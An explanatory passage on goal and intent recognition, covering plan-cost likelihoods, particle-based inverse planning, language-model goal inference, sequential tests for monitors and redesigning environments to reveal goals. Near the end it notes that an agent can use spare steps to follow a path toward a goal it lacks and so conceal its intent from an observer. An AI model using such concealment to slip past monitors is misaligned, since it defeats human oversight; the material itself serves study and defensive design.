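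The 8% may be too generous. The network's input at each step includes the current action as well as earlier ones, so its weights may already reflect the move it is supposed to predict.

In the third test, on recordings of people operating robot arms, the model divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Its predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried. They show the results for four because, with five or more, the segments became too short to interpret. So we can't tell how many intentions an agent really has from prediction accuracy alone.

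The model also needs the complete trajectory before it starts, so a monitor that must act while the agent is still moving can't use it. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could work step by step. It predicted about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

Two recent robot systems detect changes of goal as they happen. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate from an operator's motion whether the operator has switched goals within the last half-second. Between switches, it updates its beliefs about the target as usual. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) keeps several sets of past actions that might still be relevant and checks each against a list of known goals. If no set fits any goal, it infers that the person has switched. The method assumes that both the old and new goals are on the list, but a person whose goal was never on it would produce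 the same evidence.

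## How is the posterior computed when planning is hard?

On the open grid, the observer could get every action value by counting squares. In most problems, it must work out how to reach each candidate goal from every state the agent might pass through. The standard method, *value iteration*, gives each state a provisional value and repeatedly updates it from the values of neighbouring states until the values stop changing. The observer must run it once for each goal.

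Planning by visiting every state quickly becomes infeasible as problems grow. Among the test problems Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a taxi fetching a passenger has 125 possible states, a maze with locked doors and keys has about 100,000, and a computer network under attack has about 10³⁰. At a billion states per second, visiting each state of the network problem once would take about thirty trillion years.

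*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete, and that goal recognition by planning is no easier. No shortcut works in every case, so practical observers approximate the likelihood without computing most of the action values.

### Two planner calls per goal

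A *planner* is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It can ignore most states, because it needs only one good route. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed how to get a likelihood from an ordinary planner.

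For each goal *G*, the planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions *O* in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. It then finds the cheapest plan that does not contain them. If these plans cost $c(G,O)$ and $c(G,\neg O)$, then

$$\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta\,\Delta)}$$

Observed actions are probable under a goal if reaching the goal without them would have cost the agent more than reaching it with them. Ramírez and Geffner compute both costs with an unmodified planner. They add a fact to the planning problem that becomes true only once the agent has performed all the observed actions in order. They then run the planner twice for each goal, once requiring the fact to be true at the end and once requiring it to be false, so 20 candidate goals need 40 planner calls. The method works unchanged when the observer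 misses some of the agent's actions.

Suppose the agent takes one step east on the grid and β is 1. The lowest-cost route to A that includes this step has a cost of 4, and the lowest-cost route that avoids it has a cost of 6, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood of the step given A is 0.88. For B, both routes have a cost of 5, so the likelihood is 0.5. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.64.

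| Steps seen | Belief in A, softmax at each step | Belief in A, from two plan costs |
|---|---|---|
| One east | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Two east | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Three east | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The second step east doesn't change the value in the last column, because one of B's shortest routes still includes both steps. The other nine shortest routes to B don't, but the formula leaves them out. A full calculation would add up the probabilities of all the plans that contain the observed actions, whereas the formula uses only the best plan that contains them and the best plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four equally good plans, one of which fits the observations. The likelihood should be 25%, but the formula gives 50%. They consider the approximation reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plan of each kind is unique.

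### The noisy walk

An earlier version of their method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which some optimal plan contained the observations. Ramírez and Geffner show its flaw with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, labelled A to F (separate from the two goals above). A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent reaches E, but its path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of the six goals, so the 2009 version would have ruled them all out.

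The cost-difference version ranks the goals instead. A, B and C are the most probable for the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and only E after step 11. After step 6, reaching A by the observed path costs 11.2, compared with 8.1 by a route that avoids that path, a difference of about 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8, so with β at 1, C is about seven and a half times as probable as A.

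### Accuracy and running time

The best-known test is Block Words, in which an agent stacks six lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of 20 words. Ramírez and Geffner chose a word, generated an optimal plan for it and gave the program a random sample of the plan's actions. They compared a planner that always finds an optimal plan, one that returns the best plan it can find within a time limit, and a greedy one that returns the first plan it finds. Each cell below gives the share of problems in which the chosen word was among the top-ranked words, followed by the average number of words tied at the top.

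| Actions seen | Optimal planner | Time-limited planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100%, 6 tied | 75%, 4.75 tied | 0%, 1.67 tied |
| 30% | 100%, 3.25 tied | 100%, 3 tied | 50%, 2 tied |
| 50% | 100%, 2.23 tied | 100%, 2.23 tied | 54%, 1.23 tied |
| 70% | 100%, 1.27 tied | 100%, 1.27 tied | 73%, 1.2 tied |
| 100% | 100%, 1.13 tied | 100%, 1.13 tied | 73%, 1.07 tied |

The optimal planner's perfect score is less impressive at 10%, because six words are tied and an observer who picked one at random would usually be wrong. The greedy planner produces fewer ties but often leaves out the true word, because it overestimates costs and an error in either of the two costs can change which goal looks best.

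The optimal planner took about 20 minutes per problem when it was given 10% of the actions and 35 minutes when it was given all of them. The time-limited planner took four minutes, and the greedy planner took less than one. In easier problems, where a simulated hacker attacked a network of up to 20 machines, even the greedy planner always ranked the true goal at the top, within six seconds.

These tests provide little evidence of how well the method tolerates mistakes by the agent, since the agents in four of the six problem sets, including Block Words, followed optimal plans. In the two sets with imperfect plans, the optimal planner still ranked the true goal at the top at least 88% of the time, but it had only two or three goals to choose from. The method also requires that actions have fully predictable outcomes and that both the agent and the observer know the starting state.

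*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses a planner to model someone watching an agent. Observed actions score 1 if they fit an optimal plan for a goal, and more wasteful actions score less.

One method saves computation by doing no planning during observation. A *landmark* for a goal is an action that every plan for it must include, such as picking up the only key to a room. A program can find most landmarks in advance, then score each goal by the fraction of its landmarks observed so far. In tests by Gusmão and colleagues on stacking problems with about 20 goals, this took two or three seconds per problem. The true goal was among the top-ranked goals 44% of the time when a tenth of the actions had been observed, and always when all of them had. However, the score is not a likelihood, and it does not penalize wandering, since wasted steps never lower the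 fraction.

### An agent that plans only a little way ahead

The planner-based methods still compute how a nearly perfect agent would reach each goal. But if planning is hard for the observer, it is presumably hard for the agent too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) accounts for this by modeling an agent that looks ahead for a while, carries out what it has found so far, and then looks ahead again.

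The imagined agent first draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before acting. This budget averaged 38 in the main experiments. The agent tends to examine promising states first, choosing state *s* next with probability proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$, where *f* is the cost of getting to *s* plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal *g*, and γ here sets the noise in the search. This softmax applies only to which states the agent examines. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to the last state it selected, and it plans again only when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

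The observer can't sum over all the plans the agent might make, so it samples hypotheses called *particles*, each consisting of one goal and one partial plan.

1. The observer draws the particles' goals from the prior and gives every particle the same weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, it extends the plan of any particle that has run out of planned actions, using the limited search just described.
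3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle's plan were the agent's real one. A small allowance for faulty observation keeps this probability above zero.
4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, it *resamples*, which means copying particles in proportion to their weights and dropping the rest.
5. It may also *rejuvenate* the sample, by trying out goals close to the agent's present position, or by replanning from the point where a particle's plan and the agent's path diverged.

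The belief in a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. Suppose five particles on the grid have goal A and plan to go east, and five have goal B, of which two plan to go east and three north. The agent goes east, which the observer considers 0.9 probable under a plan to go east and 0.1 under a plan to go north. The A particles now weigh 4.5 and the B particles 2.1, so the belief in A is 0.68. After resampling, about seven of the ten particles will have goal A, and most of the B particles will be ones that planned to go east.

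This saves computation because the observer never plans further than the imagined agent does, and most particles need no new planning at a given step. In the maze with doors and keys, SIPS examined about 2,100 states per problem and took 0.86 seconds per step. A softmax observer that ran value iteration on randomly chosen states made 250,000 updates and took 154 seconds per step. Despite the extra computation, its probability for each of the three goals stayed at 0.33.

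### Why softmax noise misreads backtracking

In the maze, each key opens one door, and the agent wants one of three coloured gems. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, the blue gem lies behind two doors. The agent picks up one key, walks past a second, opens the first door, then goes back for the second key. People who watched this at first thought the agent most likely wanted the yellow gem, which needs only one key, but switched to blue when it turned back. SIPS did the same, and its probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.99. The softmax observer kept favouring yellow after the agent turned back, and its correlation was 0.80.

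The softmax rule treats each step as a separate choice with its own chance of error. Suppose the agent takes six steps from the forgotten key to the door, with a cost of 1 per step and β at 1. If the agent wants the blue gem, all six steps are mistakes, and each adds about 2 to the log-odds of yellow. On the way back, each step is a mistake for an agent that wants the yellow gem and subtracts about 2, so the observer returns to its earlier belief only after all six steps. Meanwhile, the observer explains the walk back as a series of accidental missteps by an agent that wants the yellow gem.

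In the planning model, the agent made only one mistake, which was to stop searching before it noticed the second door. The six steps followed from that. Once the agent plans again and finds that it needs another key, it is likely to turn back under the model, so a few steps are enough to change the observer's mind.

The two models differ even more when the agent makes a mistake it can't undo. In another example, the agent uses its only key on the first of the two doors and can never reach the blue gem. SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that looks only a short way ahead would make this mistake. A planner-based observer can't infer this, because no plan for the blue gem now exists.

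Eight people judged ten paths through such mazes, and six of the paths were wasteful or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the softmax observer. With so few judges, this is only a pilot study, and the comparison also puts the softmax observer at a disadvantage. That observer's action values came from a reward at the goal that shrinks by 10% for every step of delay, instead of a fixed penalty per step. If the reward is 1, even with the higher β of 5 that the researchers used for such comparisons, a step towards a goal is at most 2.6 times as likely as a step away, and less if the goal is distant. On the grid with β at 1, the ratio was 7.4. The shrinking reward also makes the softmax observer favour nearby goals, as the researchers note. Some of the gap between the two correlations may therefore come from these settings rather than from attributing errors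 to the actions.

### How accurate the method is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then measured accuracy against known goals, on simulated paths that were partly optimal and partly generated by the limited planner. The table shows accuracy at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way along each path. The softmax observer had an unfair advantage because it computed its action values using states from the test paths, which a real observer could not do.

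| Problem | SIPS: true goal ranked first | Softmax: true goal ranked first | SIPS: probability of true goal | Softmax: probability of true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 56%, 67% | 42%, 44%, 86% | 0.44, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.37, 0.47, 0.81 |
| Doors and keys (3 goals) | 74%, 74%, 74% | 44%, 60%, 80% | 0.37, 0.51, 0.61 | 0.37, 0.36, 0.42 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 78%, 84%, 91% | 73%, 80%, 96% | 0.47, 0.83, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.29, 0.45 |
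| Network attack (20 goals) | 65%, 87%, 87% | 94%, 100%, 100% | 0.56, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.53 |

SIPS is usually ahead early on, but by the last measurement the softmax observer ranks the true goal first more often in all four problems. Its probabilities for the true goal are low because β was 1 in these tests, so a step towards a goal was at most 1.2 times as likely as a step away, and no single action could shift the belief much. A better-chosen β would probably have brought its probabilities closer to those of SIPS.

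SIPS also stops improving in some cases, and never gets above 74% in the maze. One possible reason is that these tests left out rejuvenation, which the researchers found hard to tune. With only ten particles per goal, resampling can remove every particle for the true goal, and only rejuvenation can then restore that goal.

They also adapted the planner-based method as a benchmark. On optimal paths through the maze, it ranked the true goal first every time at all three points, while SIPS did so 73%, 73% and 80% of the time. The benchmark took up to 30 times as long as SIPS. So computing full plans gives better answers when agents plan well and there is enough time, and SIPS is most useful for quick inference about agents that don't plan far ahead. Three-quarters of the way along paths made by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words.

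### Goals that can be anywhere

Particles also help when the candidate goals form a continuum. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, describe an agent heading for an unknown region of a plane or of three-dimensional space. Each particle holds a possible centre and radius for the region, and a time by which the agent means to arrive. The observer assumes that it knows the agent's steering rule, so it calculates where the agent should be by now under each particle and gives more weight to particles whose predictions are closer to the measured position. When it resamples, it scatters some new particles at random, in case the true goal lies where there are no particles.

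Reporting a single best guess can mislead. Wang and colleagues imagine three particles in different places with nearly equal weights. The heaviest has a weight of just over a third, so it is probably wrong, and the average of the three may lie outside every region the particles represent. They therefore report a spread of probability around all the heavier particles. The observer's estimates were fast and accurate in simulations where the agents followed the assumed steering rule. A person who strolls, or stops to look at a phone, would fit the model less well.

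### Where the list of goals comes from

Every method so far starts with a given list or range of goals, but real observers must often come up with the possible goals themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* by removing the word list from Block Words. The goal could be any English word the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities.

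The program proposes possible goals based on what the agent has built so far. If the agent puts *i* on top of *nk*, the program might use a simple model of English spelling to propose "pink". Suppose the agent then puts *t* on top of *p*. The spelling model still generates "pink" because the stack still reads *ink*. But the agent would have to move *t* off again to spell "pink", so inverse planning makes the word improbable, and the program soon drops it.

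The program gives each newly proposed goal the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g,\ \text{plans},\ \text{actions})}{Q(g \mid \text{latest state and action})}$$

where *Q* is the probability that the spelling model would propose the goal *g*. The numerator is the prior times the likelihood of everything seen so far. Dividing by *Q* prevents a word from gaining belief merely because it comes to mind easily. If the cues suggest "pink" ten times as often as another word, each "pink" particle gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have had.

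A hundred people played this version, typing in guesses and deleting them as the tower grew. The researchers measured how much the program's probabilities overlapped with the distribution of people's guesses, where 1 means complete agreement. The program scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many particles it used. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and the spelling model without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The differences are small, but the program matched people best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time, which suggests that people consider very few. With that limit, it also held on to "atom" and "custom" for too long when the first moves were misleading, as people did.

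The analysis left out 175 of the 800 sets of responses, mostly because the participants had added guesses but never removed any. These participants may have misunderstood the instructions, as the researchers assume. But if some of them just didn't reconsider old guesses, excluding their responses made people look more like a model that revises its guesses.

A language model can suggest goals in settings where spelling rules can't, such as a kitchen. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use one in a cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. If a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the language model lists dishes that fit, scores each against the person's words and actions, and revises the list after every step. The language model produces these scores directly, without a planning model.

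The robot can also ask a question when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its belief, exceeds the penalty for interrupting times the logarithm of the number of dishes on its list. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. With four equally likely dishes, the robot asks as soon as the penalty is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it waits until the penalty is below 0.42. In the cooking tests, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that relied on speech alone or actions alone.

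*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses about an agent's preferences and to estimate how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then computes the posterior with Bayes' rule. This method doesn't require anyone to write a planning model, but the likelihoods are only as good as the language model's predictions of what a person would do.

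In the first test, an agent walks past a Chinese restaurant until it can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The method, using GPT-4o to supply 20 hypotheses and the likelihoods, gave this ranking a probability of 48%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1% when asked for the probabilities directly, and 12% when told to reason through the same steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent ignored it, the method correctly gave this ranking almost no probability.

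Gelpí and colleagues repeated the test with seven language models on ten different paths. The results correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer for all seven models when code did the arithmetic, but for only three when the language model did it. GPT-4o did equally well either way, so separate code seems to help mainly by doing the calculation for weaker models. On 300 questions about what someone searching a flat is looking for, the method with GPT-4 was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people.

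### Language models that write the planning model

A language model can instead describe the problem and leave a planner to compute the likelihoods. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give Gemini 2.0 Flash the written rules of a situation and a series of pictures. The model writes out the possible actions and their effects in a standard planning language, lists what the agent might want and believe, and translates the pictures into states, one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS then does the inference. The observer can therefore handle new rules without anyone programming them in.

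The researchers compared its answers with people's in Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenarios and in a puzzle about an astronaut collecting packages on the way to a space station. In the puzzle, the observer must infer how tiring each kind of ground is and how much each package is worth. As a check, the researchers also had Gemini write the same model and then answer the questions itself, without the inference program. The table gives correlations with human judgments.

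| Judgment | Full method | Same model, Gemini answers | OpenAI's o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs about the trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Student's tastes | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of the astronaut's packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Effort of crossing the ground | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

The second column shows that Gemini could describe the problem adequately but could not draw the right conclusions from its description, so most of the full method's success comes from the inference program. The full method's advantage over o3, a much larger model trained to reason, is less consistent. In five versions of the maze with doors and keys, the full method scored between 0.74 and 0.79, about as well as one half of the human participants predicted the other half. o3 scored slightly higher in two versions and much lower in one, where a key could open several doors (0.52 against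 0.75). Stronger reasoning models have been released since.

The program rejects a generated model that won't run, but a model can run and still have the rules wrong. This was unlikely in these tests, because the instructions spelled out every action and even said that agents can't walk through buildings. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people usually work out such rules for themselves, and that the method does not yet handle continuous movement or scenes that don't divide into squares.

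### Networks that learn to read goals

An observer that will watch many agents in the same environment can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to infer goals from behaviour. Training is slow, but each inference afterwards is quick, and nobody has to write down the rules of the environment.

*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train networks that act towards the candidate goals, then compares the observed behaviour with what those networks would do. The method matched the best existing ones on problems with discrete states and beat them on continuous movement, with less computing time and memory. Other researchers, such as Elhadad and colleagues, train such networks on recordings of agents, including biased agents.

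Adding a goal to such a system normally requires more training. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) avoids this with a network that maps each trajectory to a point in an abstract space. The network learns to place trajectories close together if they lead to the same goal and far apart if they don't. The observer can then add a goal from as little as one example of an agent pursuing it, and recognise later attempts because their points are close to the example's.

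*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) compares a trained network with inverse planning. The test uses simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 places, such as cafés and classrooms, some of which the pedestrian might wrongly believe to be closed. The network takes as input a pedestrian's earlier walks and the first part of the current one. It estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are open, and uses both estimates to predict the destination. The inverse planner is a Bayesian observer whose prior comes from how often the pedestrian has visited each place, and whose likelihood comes from a softmax rule that favours steps towards the goal.

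| Share of the walk seen | Network correct | Bayesian observer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway through a walk, a pedestrian's habits matter more, and the network seems to capture them slightly better than a simple count of visits. By the end, the route nearly determines the destination, and the Bayesian observer does much better than the network. The observer has an advantage here because the simulated pedestrians took almost the shortest path, as its likelihood assumes. The network also has a design fault, as Doering and colleagues point out. It averages over all the steps of the walk, so it gives little weight to the last one, which is the destination itself.

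The network was about as accurate for pedestrians it had never seen. It was much worse at identifying places that a pedestrian wrongly believed to be closed, scoring 33% on a scale where 100% means finding every such place with no false alarms. Training required every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. The simulator could supply these, but records of real people's movements do not include them.

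## How much must be observed before the intent is clear?

In the test with simulated pedestrians, the Bayesian observer was usually wrong early in a walk and nearly always right at the end. How quickly an observer becomes nearly certain depends on how differently the agent would act under each candidate goal. With two candidate goals, the observer can estimate in advance how many steps that will take.

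### The evidence in an average step

Each action adds its log-likelihood ratio to the observer's log-odds. If the agent wants A, the average amount added in state *s* is

$$D(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_a P(a \mid s,A)\,\log\frac{P(a \mid s,A)}{P(a \mid s,B)}$$

This quantity is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two predicted action distributions. It is zero when both goals predict the same action probabilities and positive otherwise. A single step may point to the wrong goal, but on average the evidence favours the true one.

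If the divergence is the same at every step, the log-odds of the true goal drift upwards at a steady rate, and

$$\text{steps needed} \approx \frac{\text{required log-odds} - \text{initial log-odds}}{D}$$

Starting from even odds, a belief of 95% requires log-odds of log 19, or 2.94.

On the open grid, with β at 1, the divergence at the start is 0.29 if the agent wants A and 0.40 if it wants B. The two figures differ because an agent that wants B goes north 44% of the time, and a step north is strong evidence against A. At (2,0), where the routes separate, the divergence is 1.23 for either goal. If the agent wants A, a step there provides, on average, about four times as much evidence as a step at the start.

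With more than two candidate goals, the observer has to gather enough evidence against each wrong goal. The one that takes longest to rule out is usually the one whose predicted actions are most like those for the true goal.

### A corridor with a goal at each end

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, with goal A at the east end and goal B at the west end. It can only step east or west, and each step has a reward of −1. A step toward its goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it, so the agent steps toward its goal with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, or 88% when β is 1.

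Every step east adds 2β to the log-odds of A, and every step west subtracts 2β. If the agent wants A, the average gain per step is

$$2\beta\,\big[P(\text{east}) - P(\text{west})\big] = 2\beta \tanh\beta$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh β, is the difference between the two probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the average number of steps before the observer's belief in A reaches 95%, when the agent wants A and the corridor is long enough.

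| β | Chance of a step in the right direction | Average gain in log-odds per step | Steps to 95% from even odds | Steps to 95% from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 24.5 | 82 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 5.97 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Dividing 2.94 by the drift gives 1.9 steps at β = 1, which underestimates the average because the formula ignores the size of the jumps. The log-odds move by 2 at a time, so the observer must see two more steps east than west, which brings the log-odds to 4 and the belief to 98%. At β = 0.25 the jumps are smaller, and the formula's answer of 24.0 steps is close to the true average.

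A low β slows the observer because each step is weaker evidence and more of the steps go the wrong way. For small β the drift is about 2β², so halving β makes the wait about four times as long.

Individual agents vary a lot around these averages. At β = 1, the observer reaches 95% after two steps for 78% of the agents that want A, and within four steps for 94% of them. At β = 0.25, the standard deviation is about 20 steps.

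### When to stop watching

The observer also needs a rule for when to stop. The standard one is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The observer chooses two error rates it can tolerate: α, the chance of deciding for A when the agent wants B, and δ, the chance of the opposite mistake. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios, starting from zero, and decides for A when the total reaches

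$$u = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\alpha}$$

The observer decides for B when the total falls to $\log\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$, and keeps watching while the total is between the two thresholds. If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to 95% belief in one goal or the other when the observer starts from even odds.

The error bound follows from the threshold. Any trajectory that ends with a decision for A is at least $e^u$ times as probable under A as under B. The same holds for the total probability of all such trajectories, so the observer decides for A at least $e^u$ times as often when the agent wants A as when it wants B. The probability of deciding for A when the agent wants A is at most one, so the probability of deciding for A when the agent wants B is at most $e^{-u}$. This argument doesn't depend on how long the observer watches, so checking after every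 step does not raise the error rate above the bound.

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) presents the method as a way of collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to act, with the investigator choosing what risks of error are acceptable. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof assumes that every observation is drawn from the same distribution, as in the corridor. In a building where some stretches reveal more than others, the error bound still holds, but another test with error rates as low may need fewer observations on average.

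A monitor often needs only one of the two thresholds. It raises an alarm if the evidence for a harmful goal becomes strong enough, and otherwise keeps watching. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that such a monitor, with false-alarm rate α, needs at least log(1/α)/*D* observations on average to detect the harmful goal. In the corridor at β = 1, a monitor that raises the alarm after two more steps east than west has a false-alarm rate of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. The bound is then 4/1.52, or 2.6 steps. This rule meets the bound exactly, so no rule with the same false-alarm rate can be faster on average.

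All of this assumes that the observer has the right action probabilities. An unusually long wait can show that it doesn't. In the corridor, an agent with β = 1 that wants either A or B has only about one chance in 2,400 of leaving the observer undecided after ten steps. If the agent is still near the middle by then, it probably wants something else, or it is much more erratic than the observer assumed. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) generalize this check in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*. They compute a distribution over how many observations it should take to identify a hypothesis, and use it to detect that the right hypothesis is not on the list. The check would miss an agent that heads steadily for an unlisted goal beyond A, because the observer would quickly settle on A.

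### Rare intents and false alarms

Suppose only one agent in 1,000 wants A, and A is something a monitor should prevent. At β = 1, the monitor must now see five more steps east than west before its belief that the agent wants A reaches 95%, which takes 6.6 steps on average instead of 2.6.

A monitor that ignored the prior would raise an alarm after a lead of two steps. Of every 1,000 agents, it would flag the one that wants A and about 18 of the 999 that don't. Only about 5% of its alarms would be correct, even though its false-alarm rate is 1.8%. Waiting for a lead of five steps cuts false alarms to about one in every 22,000 agents that don't want A, and 96% of the alarms are then correct.

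The extra evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the goal's rarity. If a goal is ten times rarer, the monitor needs another 2.3 in log-odds, which takes about 1.5 more steps at β = 1 and about 19 more at β = 0.25. But the agent may arrive before the monitor reaches 95%. Reaching 95% requires a lead of five steps, meaning that the agent is five squares closer to A than when it started, which is impossible if A was only four squares away. At β = 0.25, it requires a lead of 20 squares.

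Whether 95% is the right threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. If the monitor has to choose now, and its belief in A is *p*, it should intervene when

$$p \times \text{cost of a miss} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

A threshold of 95% is right if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is only about 1%. In the corridor at β = 1, a monitor with this lower threshold and a prior of 1 in 1,000 should act after a lead of two steps. The monitor that ignored the prior followed the same rule, so 18 false alarms for every correct one can be acceptable. The monitor should still report the probability as 5% rather than 98%, since whoever responds to the alarm may weigh the two errors differently.

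### Stretches that fit both goals

How clear the intent is depends on the sum of the divergences along the route. The number of steps can mislead, because the divergence changes from place to place. When B lies directly behind A, the divergence is zero all the way to A, so watching the agent up to that point doesn't help tell which one it is heading for.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long an environment can keep an agent's goal ambiguous. Their *worst-case distinctiveness* is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal path to two different goals. Despite the name, a high value means that the goals are hard to tell apart. In their example, a passenger enters an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. She can walk four steps straight ahead before she has to turn toward one set of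 gates, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

To compute it, a planner directs two imaginary agents from the same starting point, one to each goal, with a tiny discount for every step they take together. The discount is too small to draw either agent off an optimal path, so they stay together as long as their optimal paths allow. The number of steps they share before separating is the value for that pair of goals. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest value.

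On the open grid, the worst-case distinctiveness of A and B is 2, because a shortest path to either goal can start with the same two steps east. But after those two steps, a softmax observer already assigns A a probability of 72%. Worst-case distinctiveness includes only evidence that would rule out a goal if the agent were optimal, so it leaves out the weaker evidence from how many good alternatives the agent passed up.

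### Changing the environment

Whoever controls the building can make goals easier to recognise. In the airport example, a single barrier in front of the entrance forces the passenger to turn left or right with her first step. This lowers the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without making either route longer. Keren and colleagues' program searches for the smallest set of blocked actions that gives the greatest reduction without lengthening the shortest route to any goal.

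The gains were smaller in the 2014 tests. The program found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one set of navigation tasks, but in only 9% of the Block Words problems. These improvements saved about 3.4 steps on average in three of the four problem sets and one step in Block Words.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, ran larger tests in which the designer could make up to four changes. The designer could block an action or prevent one action from immediately following another. They also calculated how the measure rises when agents may waste a few steps.

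| Problem set | Worst-case distinctiveness, optimal agents | Average reduction from redesign | Worst-case distinctiveness, up to three wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 1.29 | 12.1 |
| Block Words | 7.0 | 0.52 | 10.1 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 0.25 | 8.5 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 1.01 | 5.3 |

Redesign nearly removed the ambiguity in the campus problems, but on the grid an optimal agent could still take almost nine steps before its goal was clear. When some actions in the intrusion problems were invisible to the observer, the worst-case distinctiveness (the most steps an agent can take before its goal is clear) was 3.5. Blocking actions didn't lower it, but improving the sensors to reveal up to four of the hidden actions lowered it by 1.73 on average.

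The last column shows how much these figures depend on agents being optimal. In the airport, a passenger who is allowed to waste two steps can conceal her goal for six steps instead of four, and the single barrier no longer helps. Three barriers reduce this concealment to 0 steps again. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) covers both agents that wander by accident and those that do so on purpose. An agent that wanders on purpose can use its spare steps to follow an optimal path to a goal it doesn't have.

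Both analyses put a fixed limit on the waste. The softmax rule sets no limit because it gives every wrong step some probability, so no number of steps guarantees that the goal is clear. A designer who expects noisily rational agents would have to aim for a low probability of confusion.

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, replace the optimal agent with a model of how people move. They had 200 people play 15 navigation games each on a 6-by-6 grid, and trained a neural network on most of the moves. The network correctly predicted 84% of moves by players it had not seen, compared with 71% for the assumption that people take the shortest path. The 71% figure probably understates how efficient the players were, because some of the misses may have been different routes of the same length.

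A second group of 200 people then played on 30 grids, either in their original form or redesigned by one of three methods with up to 20 changes. The researchers measured how often people with different goals made the same moves, and how soon a Bayesian observer could tell their goals apart. The grids designed with the model of human behaviour did best on both measures. The observer's likelihoods came from that same model, which may have favoured those grids on the second measure, but the count of shared moves doesn't depend on the model.

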